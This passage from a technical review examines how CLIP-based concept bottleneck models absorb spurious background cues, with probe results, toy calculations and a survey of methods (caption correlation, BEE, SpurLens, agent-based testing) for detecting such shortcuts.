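and the second term is zero only if the scenery's vector is perpendicular to the concept's. For example, imagine a space with just two axes, one for webbed feet and one for water, and let the text vector for "webbed feet" be (0.8, 0.6) because CLIP has mostly seen such feet near water (the numbers are invented). An albatross in a forest, at (0.7, 0), scores 0.56. A crow over a lake, at (0, 0.7), scores 0.42, three quarters as much, without having webbed feet at all. An albatross over a lake scores 0.98.

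Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP in a different way. Their model can run on any image network, and CLIP is needed only to train its concept layer. They ask the language model GPT-3 for a list of concepts and compute a table of CLIP scores with one row per training image and one column per concept. Then they train a linear layer on top of the chosen network so that each of its outputs follows one column of the table. They measure the agreement as

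similarity = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where q lists the output's values over all the training images and p lists CLIP's scores for the same images. They first shift and scale both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cube every entry. Cubing gives the most weight to the images with extreme scores, since an image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above it counts as 1. If CLIP's highest scores for "webbed feet" all belong to ducks on lakes, those pictures largely determine what the layer learns.

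The method scaled to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where it used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. For birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used a network trained on the CUB photographs, so CLIP's pre-training did not affect its features. But the concept layer was still trained to match CLIP's scores. The method discards a concept if the similarity between the layer's scores and CLIP's on validation images is below 0.45, but it does not check either set of scores against what the pictures show. A "webbed feet" score that depends on the water will therefore pass if CLIP's score depends on the water too.

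The layer can also learn a shortcut that CLIP doesn't have. It learns from the task's training images, and if nearly all the waterbirds in them are on water, it can match CLIP's "webbed feet" column partly by detecting water. The concept list can introduce scenery too, because one of the three GPT-3 prompts is for the things most commonly seen around a class, although Oikarinen and colleagues left that prompt out for birds.

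### Recovering the background from bird concepts

Kim and colleagues tested whether leaving the background out of the concept list is enough to keep information about it out of the concept scores. They built bottlenecks for Waterbirds with the 112 CUB concepts, all of which describe the bird's appearance. They then trained a probe to predict from the concept scores whether the background was land or water.

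| Input to the probe | Accuracy in predicting the background |
|---|---|
| Standard network (ResNet-50) | 90.1% |
| Concept scores of a Post-hoc bottleneck with CLIP | 72.8% |
| Concept scores of an annotation-based bottleneck | 53.0% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

The Post-hoc model's scores for beaks, wings and feet retained more than half of the standard network's advantage over guessing when used to predict the background. The annotation-based model used the same 112 concepts, but its extractor was a ResNet-50 trained on each species' majority-vote labels. Its scores contained almost no information about the background.

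The 53.0% is harder to interpret than the 72.8% because Kim and colleagues do not report which images they used to train the probe. In the Waterbirds training set, the type of bird matches the background in 95% of the images. A probe trained on those images can do well by predicting "water" whenever the bird is a waterbird, but this rule gives only 50% on a test set where birds and backgrounds are independent. Accurate bird concepts make the rule especially easy to learn. The annotation-based scores could therefore contain some background information that the probe never learned to use. Training the probe on images with equal numbers of each type of bird on each background would show whether they do. The 72.8% doesn't have this problem, since a probe can exceed 50% on balanced images only by using background information.

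### How weak signals add up

A probe can succeed even if each of the 112 scores carries little information about the background. In a toy model with invented numbers, each score averages 0.1 standard deviations above its midpoint when the background is water and 0.1 below it when the background is land. The remaining variation is noise that is independent across scores. Guessing "water" whenever a single score is above its midpoint, and "land" otherwise, is then correct with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

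Adding up n scores multiplies the signal by n but the noise only by √n, so the accuracy becomes

Φ(0.1 × √n).

For 112 scores this is Φ(1.06), about 86%. A person who inspected the scores one at a time would find each nearly useless for guessing the background, although all of them together are usually enough to guess it correctly.

Cutting every score at its midpoint leaves only a yes or a no. Each answer still predicts the background correctly 54% of the time, and a majority vote over all 112 is right about 80% of the time. Many bird concepts are rare, so their cuts would fall far from the midpoint and discard more information. But even if only one image in ten gets a "yes" for each concept, the combined answers are right about 73% of the time.

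Under the same model, the 72.8% that Kim and colleagues obtained requires a signal of only 0.057 standard deviations in each score, which makes a single score right 52.3% of the time. Converting the scores to yes/no values would lower the 72.8% to about 69%, or about 64% for rare concepts, still well above the annotation-based model's 53.0%.

Assuming independent noise overstates the accuracy of the combined scores, because scores for concepts such as "black wings" and "black back" tend to rise and fall together. If the noise in every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.1, the original signal of 0.1 standard deviations per score would give only 62% accuracy from all 112 scores. Each score would then need a signal of about 0.2 standard deviations to produce the observed 72.8%. Cutting the scores at the midpoint would reduce accuracy even less in this case, by under one percentage point,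 because it also weakens the correlations in the noise.

### Two explanations, one comparison

Kim and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap between 72.8% and 53.0%. CLIP may have learned a bias from its pre-training data, in which features of waterbirds often appear against the sea and features of landbirds against forests. Or the gap may come from leakage, where soft scores pass on unintended information that hard scores would block.

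The toy model is evidence that soft scores are not the main cause, since converting them to yes/no values removes only a minor part of the signal. Saralajew and colleagues' audit is further evidence, because rounding the scores of a jointly trained bird model lowered their probe's accuracy by only half a percentage point. However, that probe predicted species, and the scores of a model trained on concept labels may be closer to 0 and 1 than CLIP's.

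The comparison can't show whether the extractor's training or leakage through soft scores explains the difference, because the two models differ in both training and score type. The Post-hoc model takes its scores from CLIP, which learned from captions, and keeps them as real numbers. The annotation-based model starts from an ImageNet network and trains it on concept labels, and Kim and colleagues class its scores as hard. Running the probe again on rounded Post-hoc scores and on the annotation-based extractor's unrounded outputs would separate the two explanations. If the rounded CLIP scores still gave about 70%, the extractor's training would be the likely cause. If the result fell to about 53%, the likely cause would be leakage through soft scores.

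The explanations are also compatible, because a soft score can only leak what the encoder has put into the image vector. Some leakage would occur even if CLIP had never associated webbed feet with water. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 112 phrases with unrelated directions span 112 dimensions. A background direction unrelated to the phrases will still have, on average, about √(112/1000), or a third, of its length inside that span. A probe can use this part by combining the scores.

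A simple control would be to repeat the test with 112 phrases about something else, such as furniture. If the probe recovered the background equally well, the result would be weak evidence about how CLIP represents birds. De Santis and colleagues found that bottlenecks built on random words are far more accurate than chance, which makes this outcome plausible.

### Where the encoder's bias comes from

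The most direct evidence that pre-training data creates such biases comes from *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025). The paper found that the similarity between two images in an encoder's space depends on how the images were taken and processed, as well as on what they show. The camera model and the amount of JPEG compression both affect this similarity, although people can rarely see either in the picture.

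In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause by training networks on data with known correlations. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. Each image got its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. When p was zero, a linear probe on the trained network's features predicted the JPEG setting only slightly better than chance. As p rose, probing became more accurate, both for the JPEG setting and for resizing, camera make and lens aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. Strong correlations made the network worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs.

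Stojnić and colleagues ran a similar experiment with captions. About 40 million images in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, come with camera data. They grouped the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that exposure times differ between birds and kitchens. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was stronger than in the full data, about the same, or weaker, and trained networks from scratch on each subset with CLIP's training objective. The type of camera interfered most with matching pictures by content in the network trained on the strongest association, and tended to interfere least in the one trained on the weakest. The strength of the association was less clearly related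 to how well a probe could predict the camera settings from the features.

These experiments support the first explanation in general, but they varied camera settings, not scenery. CLIP's training explains even more directly why it stores scenery. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and a caption such as "a duck on a lake" mentions the lake, so an image vector without information about the lake would match the caption less well. The stored background becomes a bias only when it also raises the score of a phrase about the bird.

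Background information is also accessible within the encoder. *From Weights to Concepts* split the last four layers of a large CLIP model into 4,096 components, found some that represent backgrounds or locations, and showed that they could be switched off. Traces left by the camera are harder to deal with in a bottleneck, because nobody would think of adding "long exposure" to a list of bird concepts, and a person checking the scores against the photograph could not see the trace.

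### Newer and larger encoders

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared three frozen encoders, which they used without further training. Two were CLIP models, one from OpenAI and one trained on LAION. The third was SigLIP, a later Google model that judges each image-caption pair separately. They pasted the Waterbirds test birds onto new backgrounds, keeping each bird's position and size, and measured how much the difference between the "waterbird" and "landbird" scores changed when the background switched between land and water. As a control, they replaced a background with another of the same type. A ratio of 1 between the two changes would mean that the type of background made no difference.

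| Encoder | Ratio of movements | Worst-group error, species names | Worst-group error, "waterbird" and "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 30.6% | 57.2% |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 30.0% | 73.0% |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 6.7% | 51.2% |

The errors come from zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class whose name best matches the image. Each model could decline to answer for the roughly 10% of images where it was least certain. The background affected SigLIP too, but less than it affected the CLIP models. The wording of the class names also matters, because SigLIP's error was low with the names of all 200 species, but the same encoder got half of its worst group wrong when the only names were "waterbird" and "landbird". The SigLIP model also divided images into smaller patches than the two CLIP models, so its training may not be the only reason for its advantage. Sahoo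 and colleagues caution that artefacts of the pasting could contribute to the ratios.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 encoders. They used an image-editing model to create 33,000 images of objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting, such as a beach or a kitchen. To explain an encoder's mistake, they grouped similar patches of the image and hid one group at a time. They treated the groups whose removal most lowered the wrong class's score as the evidence for that class. If that evidence lay mainly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven.

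The table lists seven of the encoders. The last column shows the error rate multiplied by the share of errors driven by the background, because a more accurate model can have a higher share but make fewer errors overall.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
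| LAION CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |
| DFN CLIP, ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 |

B, L, H and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. Accuracy rises by 17 points from the weakest model to the strongest, but most models make between five and eight background-driven errors per 100 images. The improvement in newer and larger encoders comes mainly from making fewer errors of other kinds.

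Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The two SigLIP 2 models in the table fit this, but OpenAI's models don't. Their background-driven share was 14.0% with 32-pixel patches and 15.6% with 16-pixel patches. Shrinking the object had a larger effect than most differences between models. It roughly doubled the background-driven share for many encoders and raised it from 14.0% to 38.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. This matters for bird concepts because a foot or a beak takes up far less of a photograph than the whole bird does.

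### How strongly does CLIP rely on the background?

In a 2024 test of telling crabs from spiders, *Spurious Feature Eraser*, CLIP classified only about 42% of the spiders on beaches correctly.

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) concludes that CLIP has learned both the features that define a class and misleading ones, and that it often relies on the misleading ones when it classifies without further training. This is consistent with the components for backgrounds and locations that *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) identified.

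The best-known evidence from natural photographs is CounterAnimals, a dataset of 45 kinds of animal. As *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, one part shows the animals in their typical habitat and the other shows them in unusual places. CLIP models do much worse on the second part, which the dataset's creators took as a sign that CLIP partly relies on the background.

Two later papers dispute how much of the drop the background explains. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animals out with a segmentation model and placed them on plain grey. With the original backgrounds gone, the gap between the two parts shrank from 15.0 percentage points to 8.5 for a large CLIP model. The unusual backgrounds therefore explain at most about six or seven points, and the rest probably comes from pictures that are harder for other reasons.

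Agarwal and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion with their own method. They attribute 6.2% of the errors on the typical part and 7.3% on the unusual part to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. However, their count leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. In one of their examples, CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a small bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. Such reliance fails when the bird appears elsewhere.

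*From What to How*, which traces CLIP's predictions to components inside the model, is also more favourable to CLIP.

*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions of CLIP resist them better than smaller ones. This result measures how well a model separates true examples of a class from images that contain only a misleading feature, so it doesn't contradict the nearly constant error counts above, which measure something different. The paper also reports that CLIP is much weaker with ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. A CLIP-based bottleneck is also exposed to this weakness, because only a short phrase defines each of its concepts.

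On Waterbirds, the background matters more than it does on CounterAnimals. For the large CLIP model, Rubinstein and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on the original images and 96.0% on the cut-out birds. For a smaller CLIP model built on ResNet-50, the figures were 72.9% and 92.5%. These gains are probably too high, because the method used the true label to choose which cut-out to classify. When it chose without the label, the large model reached only 86.8%. On CounterAnimals, using the label made little difference to the gap.

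A bottleneck built on CLIP's scores can rely heavily on the background even if CLIP does so only modestly in zero-shot use. A zero-shot classifier compares the image with fixed class names, whereas a bottleneck's label predictor learns its weights from the task's training data. On Waterbirds, the label predictor gains accuracy by combining the weak background signals in all 112 scores, as the probe did. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 72.9% in Rubinstein and colleagues' test, while the Post-hoc bottleneck that Kim and colleagues built on a CLIP ResNet-50 reached 31.6%. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different phrases, but the 41-point gap suggests that training the label predictor on correlated data caused much of the drop in accuracy.

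## How can concepts and foundation models reveal a spurious correlation?

A concept bottleneck model's label predictor can reveal a spurious correlation through a large weight on a concept such as "a can", but only if the spurious feature is on the concept list. When it isn't, foundation models can suggest names for it, using captions of the training images or the weights of a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. These methods find many known shortcuts, but they miss cues that captions leave out, and someone still has to judge whether a named feature is spurious.

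### Reading the label predictor's weights

If the label predictor is linear, a person can sort the concepts by weight and look for any that don't belong. Kim and colleagues did this for a Label-free bottleneck trained on ImageNet-Opener. Its two largest weights for "can opener" were on "a small, handheld tool" and "a can". For "letter opener", they were on "a long, thin blade" and "a pen". A can is not part of a can opener. In the examples they show, the model recognises a can opener beside a can but misclassifies one without a can.

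The size of the weight doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. Kim and colleagues write that the model tends to misclassify can openers without cans, but in their results it classifies 82.5% of these images correctly. That is above its average of 78.0% and the 68.0% of an ordinary network. When a concept's score changes, the class score changes by that amount times the weight, so a large weight matters little if the concept's score barely varies or if other concepts outweigh it. Someone who finds a suspicious weight still has to compare the model's accuracy on images with and without the feature.

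Reading the weights also fails to reveal a spurious correlation when the concept list omits the spurious feature. The 112 bird concepts from CUB include no scenery, so no weight corresponds to the background, even when the concept scores contain information about it.

The label predictor must also be simple. Kim and colleagues' proposed bottleneck uses a small four-layer network as its label predictor, which has no single weight linking a concept to a class. They instead listed the concepts that the model detected in every correctly classified image of a can opener but not in every correctly classified image of a letter opener. The four concepts were "a round wheel blade", "a bottle opener", "a lever for opening cans" and "a counter". They consider these a good match for the class, although a counter is part of the kitchen rather than the can opener.

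### Captioning the images and correlating the words

Kim and colleagues had tried to remove such concepts before training. They began with a list of concepts proposed by GPT-3 and then searched the training images for features that might be spurious:

1. LLaVA, an open multimodal language model, describes each image in one sentence.
2. GPT-3 extracts keywords from each description, following three worked examples.
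3. A program splits the keywords into words, drops prepositions and records which words occur for each image.
4. It correlates each word with the class label, merging words of similar meaning by adding their coefficients.
5. It flags the words above a threshold and deletes every proposed concept that resembles one of them. CLIP's text encoder and a sentence-embedding model measure the resemblance.

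The measure in step 4 is the point-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For two classes and a word that is either present or absent, it equals

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here a and b count the landbird captions with and without the word, and c and d count the waterbird captions with and without it. Suppose "tree" occurs in 40 of 50 landbird captions and 10 of 50 waterbird captions. Then r = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6. On the real Waterbirds captions, "tree" had a coefficient of 0.58.

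With a threshold of 0.2, the method flagged these words:

| Class | Scenery, people and other objects | Other flagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | tree (0.58), bamboo (0.27), plant (0.24), path (0.23) | perched (0.50), surrounded (0.39), small (0.23), green (0.24) |
| Waterbird | water (0.46), beach (0.27), ship (0.26) | seagull (0.24), duck (0.21), bird (0.27), large (0.24), standing (0.20), body (0.27), background (0.27) |
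| Cat (MetaShift) | bed (0.32), couch (0.24), computer (0.44) | kitty (0.96), laying (0.33), dark (0.35) |
| Dog (MetaShift) | bike (0.25), benches (0.20), leash (0.32), frisbee (0.23), women (0.35) | puppy (0.97), small (0.27), walking (0.30), jumping (0.20), catching (0.20) |
| Can opener | can (0.39), person (0.22) | opener (0.24) |
| Letter opener | – | knife (0.52), gold (0.27), wood (0.28), surface (0.20), design (0.26) |

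The flagged words include the known spurious feature of every dataset: land and water scenery, the furniture and bikes of MetaShift, and the can. They also include candidates the datasets' creators had not planted, such as computers near cats and leashes on dogs. The method worked on MetaShift even though the training set contains no exceptions to the pattern, because it detects correlations in the data rather than a model's mistakes.

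A word's coefficient depends on how often captions mention the feature, so it can be much smaller than the correlation between the feature and the label in the images. In the Waterbirds training set, the group sizes give a correlation of 0.87 between the waterbird label and a water background, but the coefficient for "water" was only 0.46. In MetaShift, every training cat was on a sofa or a bed, yet the coefficient for "couch" barely passed the threshold.

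Rare words are even easier to miss. In the example with 50 captions per class, a word that appears in three waterbird captions and no landbird captions predicts the label perfectly whenever it occurs, but its coefficient is only 0.18. It would need to appear in four waterbird captions to pass 0.2.

Kim and colleagues varied the threshold on MetaShift. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.25 cut the number of flagged words from 16 to 11, but the filter still removed the same three concepts: "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy". At 0.33, the filter removed nothing, and the bottleneck's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.2%, while its average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 80.6%. Even without the filter, the bottleneck was 13 points better on the worst group than an ordinary network, so most of its advantage on this task doesn't come from the filter.

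### What the filter removed and what it kept

Correlation alone can't separate a spurious feature from a defining one. "Seagull" and "duck" correlate with the waterbird label because gulls and ducks are waterbirds, and "kitty" is another word for a cat. Flagging a class name does little harm, since nobody wants it as a concept, but flagging a trait of the animal does more. On Waterbirds, the filter cut the list from 444 concepts to 428. It rightly removed "a palm tree" and "a beach or ocean scene", but it also removed "a green body color", which describes a bird. This was probably because the word "green" was flagged, which often refers to leaves in captions of forest scenes.

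The paper gives the Waterbirds threshold as 0.3 in one place and 0.2 in another. The stricter threshold, 0.3, would exclude "green", "duck" and "seagull", but it would also exclude "beach", "bamboo" and "ship", which are the kind of scenery the method is meant to catch. Only "tree", "perched", "surrounded" and "water" would remain.

The filter also kept concepts that it should have removed. From the opener list, it deleted "a can", "opener", "a person", "a table" and "knife". But it left "a kitchen", "a counter", "a fridge" and "a cupboard" for can openers, and "a desk", "a mailbox", "envelopes" and "a printer" for letter openers, though none of these is part of an opener. LLaVA's one-sentence captions may have rarely mentioned the room, or the words may have been too evenly spread to pass the threshold. On MetaShift, the method flagged "women" for dogs with a coefficient of 0.35, but "a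 person" stayed on the list, presumably because the text embeddings of the two phrases were not similar enough.

The captions can also be biased. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal language models whether an object was in a picture that did not contain it. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes" for 11.2% of images that showed something commonly found near the object, and for 1.4% of images that didn't. If a captioning model makes the same kind of mistake, it will mention a can in the captions of some can-opener pictures that don't contain one, which will exaggerate the correlation.

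### Reading a classifier's weights in CLIP's space

A correlation in the data is harmful only if a model learns it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces BEE, a method that searches the weights of a trained classifier for shortcuts, working in CLIP's vector space.

BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, with one weight vector for each class. Each weight vector starts as the text vector of the class name, for example "fire truck". Training then moves it towards features that help recognise the class in the training images, which may include spurious ones. The final weight vector is still in CLIP's space, so BEE can measure which other phrases' text vectors it has become similar to.

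The candidate phrases come from captions of the training images. A language model and WordNet, a database of relations between words, remove the names of the classes and their subtypes, such as "pelican" for a bird. BEE then gives each remaining phrase c a score for each class k:

score(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − min over all classes j of wⱼ · M(c),

where wₖ is the weight vector of class k and M(c) is the text vector of the phrase. The subtraction lowers the rank of phrases that resemble every class. In an invented example, "lake" has an inner product of 0.30 with the waterbird vector and 0.12 with the landbird vector, so it scores 0.18 for waterbirds. "Photograph" has 0.25 with both and scores zero.

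To decide how many phrases to flag, BEE sorts the scores, smooths the resulting curve and draws a straight line between its ends. It cuts the list where the curve lies farthest below the line, which is roughly where the steep part ends.

On Waterbirds, BEE flagged "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. Păduraru and colleagues also applied it to ImageNet, which has no deliberately added shortcut, and found, for example, that the classifier associated firemen with fire trucks. They tested three of these associations by generating 1,000 images for each with an image generator and checking by hand that they matched the prompts.

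| Animal in the picture | What the prompt added | Accuracy without and with the addition | Most relevant wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% → 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% → 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | a man reading a newspaper in a chair | 47.5% → 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |

The firemen are the clearest case. Any additional object can distract a classifier, but distraction alone wouldn't make it answer "fire truck" for 93% of the pictures with firemen and no truck. In a smaller test with a different image generator, Păduraru and colleagues found that the classifier got half of the pictures of peafowl with firefighters wrong, each time answering "fire truck". They report the same rates for real news photographs. The other two rows are weaker evidence. In the dog pictures with shrimp, more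 than half of the answers were neither the dog nor the lobster, so the pasta or the plate probably contributed too.

Păduraru and colleagues argue that these associations come mainly from ImageNet rather than CLIP, because classifiers trained on ImageNet without CLIP make the same mistakes. But accuracy varies widely between these classifiers. AlexNet, an old network, recognised only 4.6% of the peafowl beside firemen, while the newer EfficientNetV2-S recognised 98.3%. Two published sets of weights for the same architecture, ResNet-50, scored 30.1% and 80.1%. The correlation in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but the architecture and training method affect how strongly a model relies on it.

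They also checked whether BEE's phrases are more useful than arbitrary ones. They removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set and added a penalty that keeps every class vector equally similar to each flagged phrase. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. With random phrases that had passed the same filter, it rose to only 46.6%. On CelebA, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

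BEE can flag defining features as spurious, because it treats every phrase that isn't a class name as irrelevant to the class and flags any that score high enough. For "non-blond hair" in CelebA, it flagged "man" and "hat", but also "dark", which nearly defines the class. A phrase about webbed feet could also pass the class-name filter, since feet are neither a kind of bird nor a more general term for one.

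### Shortcuts inside the concept extractor

Păduraru and colleagues object that a bottleneck, and Kim and colleagues' model in particular, can't reveal the spurious correlations that its own concept extractor has learned. They argue that even with perfect concept labels, a person couldn't see what the extractor uses to predict them. Saralajew and colleagues' audit supports this argument, since it found wing scores that depended on the bird's head. So do Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's toy models, which developed private codes.

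For a Post-hoc bottleneck built on CLIP, however, BEE's own approach offers a way around the problem. The concept scores are projections of the image vector h(x) onto text vectors Cᵢ, and a linear label predictor adds them up with weights Wₖᵢ. Apart from a constant, the score of class k is therefore

Σᵢ Wₖᵢ ⟨h(x), Cᵢ⟩ / ‖Cᵢ‖² = ⟨h(x), vₖ⟩, with vₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ Cᵢ / ‖Cᵢ‖².

The bottleneck is equivalent to a linear classifier with class vectors vₖ, so these vectors can be compared with the text vector for "lake". In the earlier two-axis example, CLIP's vector for "webbed feet" was (0.8, 0.6), where the second axis stood for water. If the waterbird class has a weight of 2 on this concept and zero on all others, its class vector is (1.6, 1.2). Its inner product with a text vector for water at (0, 1) is 1.2, which reveals the reliance on water even though no concept on the list refers to it. This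 check is valid only if the text vector for "water" is a fair substitute for pictures of water.

CLIP's own associations can be tested without a classifier. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models without class labels or a defined task. The method looks for features that are unusually common or rare among the images a model matches to a phrase. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, it found that a model associated "good person" with smiling. Applied to "webbed feet", it could show whether pictures of lakes are overrepresented among the best matches. The images would have to show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, as the Waterbirds test set does. Otherwise, lakes would be common among the correct matches too.

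None of this works directly for an annotation-based bottleneck whose extractor is an ordinary image network, because the network's internal vectors don't share a space with text. The objection holds in that case, and someone has to test the extractor by changing the images.

### Language models that propose and test cues

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated such tests in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes a feature that an image model might rely on, then generates or edits pictures to add or remove it and compares the image model's scores. Once it has settled on a description, it generates two new sets of pictures, one that should score high and one low. If the scores don't separate, it looks for a better description, for up to ten rounds.

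The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Since the agent needs only a model that gives each picture a score, it could also examine a concept bottleneck model's score for "webbed feet".

Li and colleagues evaluated the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird isn't on a beach. GPT-4 compared the agent's descriptions with those of three simpler methods and judged the agent's more accurate about 60% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference, and it doesn't measure how often the descriptions were correct.

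A second test used models that relied on two features. When a model needed both, as with a bench detector that responds only to wooden benches on beaches, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only 20%. There were only five models of each kind, but the second result is a concern because many shortcuts work this way. A Waterbirds network can predict "waterbird" from either the bird's shape or the water, and an agent that discovers the role of the shape may stop before it finds the role of the water.

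The agent also did worse when the planted dependency was unusual, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's expectations, which limit its hypotheses and can lead to confirmation bias. Language models may therefore be least likely to propose the shortcuts that surprise people.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) gives the clearest count of successes and failures. Its test involved five correlations planted in sound recordings, of which the classifiers learned four as shortcuts. The method clearly named three of the four. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the true cue was wind. It reported no shortcut in models that had none. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and planted sounds may be easier to name than accidental ones.

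SpurLens, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, tests cues on real photographs. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear near an object, and for each one, an object detector ranks the photographs by how clearly it is visible. SpurLens then compares a model's accuracy on the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and reports the cue with the largest gap. For example, Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. Selecting the largest of many gaps somewhat exaggerates its size, but the gaps were larger than those from random rankings.

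People agreed with the object detector about whether a cue was present for 93% of the sampled COCO images and 90% of those from ImageNet. These figures don't measure whether GPT-4 was right to call the cue spurious. None of these studies measures how often a language model is right that a feature is spurious and not part of what defines the class, and Li and colleagues explicitly leave that judgement to the user.

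A different approach is to decide which concepts are spurious before looking at the model. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines which concepts are valid evidence for a class such as "ox" and which are spurious, then measures how closely each important neuron of a classifier matches the two sets. This makes the standard explicit, but a cue that appears in neither set can still go unnoticed.

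### Shortcuts without names

BEE can't find a cue that captions leave out or that CLIP's vectors don't preserve. People don't mention JPEG settings when they caption a photograph, for example, but Stojnić and colleagues showed that networks can learn to associate traces of those settings with classes. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave out many details of an image, and that CLIP's vectors may not preserve low-level cues at all.

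Hosseini and colleagues drop cues such as "sunlight" because an object detector can't locate them reliably. They would rather report a few strong cues correctly than find all of them.

Other methods search a network's internal features first and name them later, or not at all. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split a network's activations into ten recurring patterns per class and examined the images the network misclassified. For each mistake, they calculated how the activations would have to change to correct it. If correcting missed waterbirds usually means adding a pattern, and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds usually means removing it, the pattern is probably a shortcut. A person can then look at the image patches that activate it most strongly.

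On Waterbirds, the suspicious patterns were mostly background, and their average correlation with the true background was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the other patterns. On CelebA, the correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other patterns. Vitry and colleagues suggest that image patches poorly capture high-level attributes such as gender. Because the method starts from mistakes, it also needs images on which the shortcut fails.

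Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts without relying on a model's mistakes. They train a second model to approximate a vision transformer's internal computation using features that people can interpret, and use its weights to measure how strongly each feature influences the others. They search for shortcuts by comparing the strength of these links with how often the linked features are active together. The links affect the transformer's decisions. Disabling the ten most strongly linked features for a class reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22% on average, while disabling random features did not reduce it. A person still has to look at the images that activate a feature to know what it represents.

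In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) use no concept names. They take images that a network assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly, and search its feature space for a small set of directions sufficient to produce that prediction for all of them. Since the images belong to different classes, whatever they share can't define the class. They then retrain the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label. Worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 80.3% for standard training, and 83.4% on CelebA, compared with 45.6%.

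Such gains don't prove that the method found the shortcut. Retraining the last layer on the same held-out images, without searching for any directions, gave 90.3% on Waterbirds and 72.2% on CelebA. Random directions also helped somewhat on a set of chest X-rays. A person could at least check the photographs for a named concept, but the only evidence for an unnamed direction is the change in accuracy.

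## Can foundation models label the concepts in place of people?

Foundation models can label concepts well enough to train a classifier that resists a background shortcut, but the labels can be poor. In the main experiment, about four out of five "yes" labels contradicted the human ones. Newer models label everyday objects much more accurately, but they still struggle with fine details and sometimes report things that are typical of a scene but absent from the picture.

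### One question for each concept and image

Kim and colleagues found that concept scores trained on human yes/no labels revealed far less about the background than CLIP's scores did. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers collected answers from a multimodal language model instead. For each training image and each concept left after filtering, a program sent LLaVA-v1.5-13B the image with a question such as "Does the object have a sharp blade?" and recorded the answer as 1 or 0.

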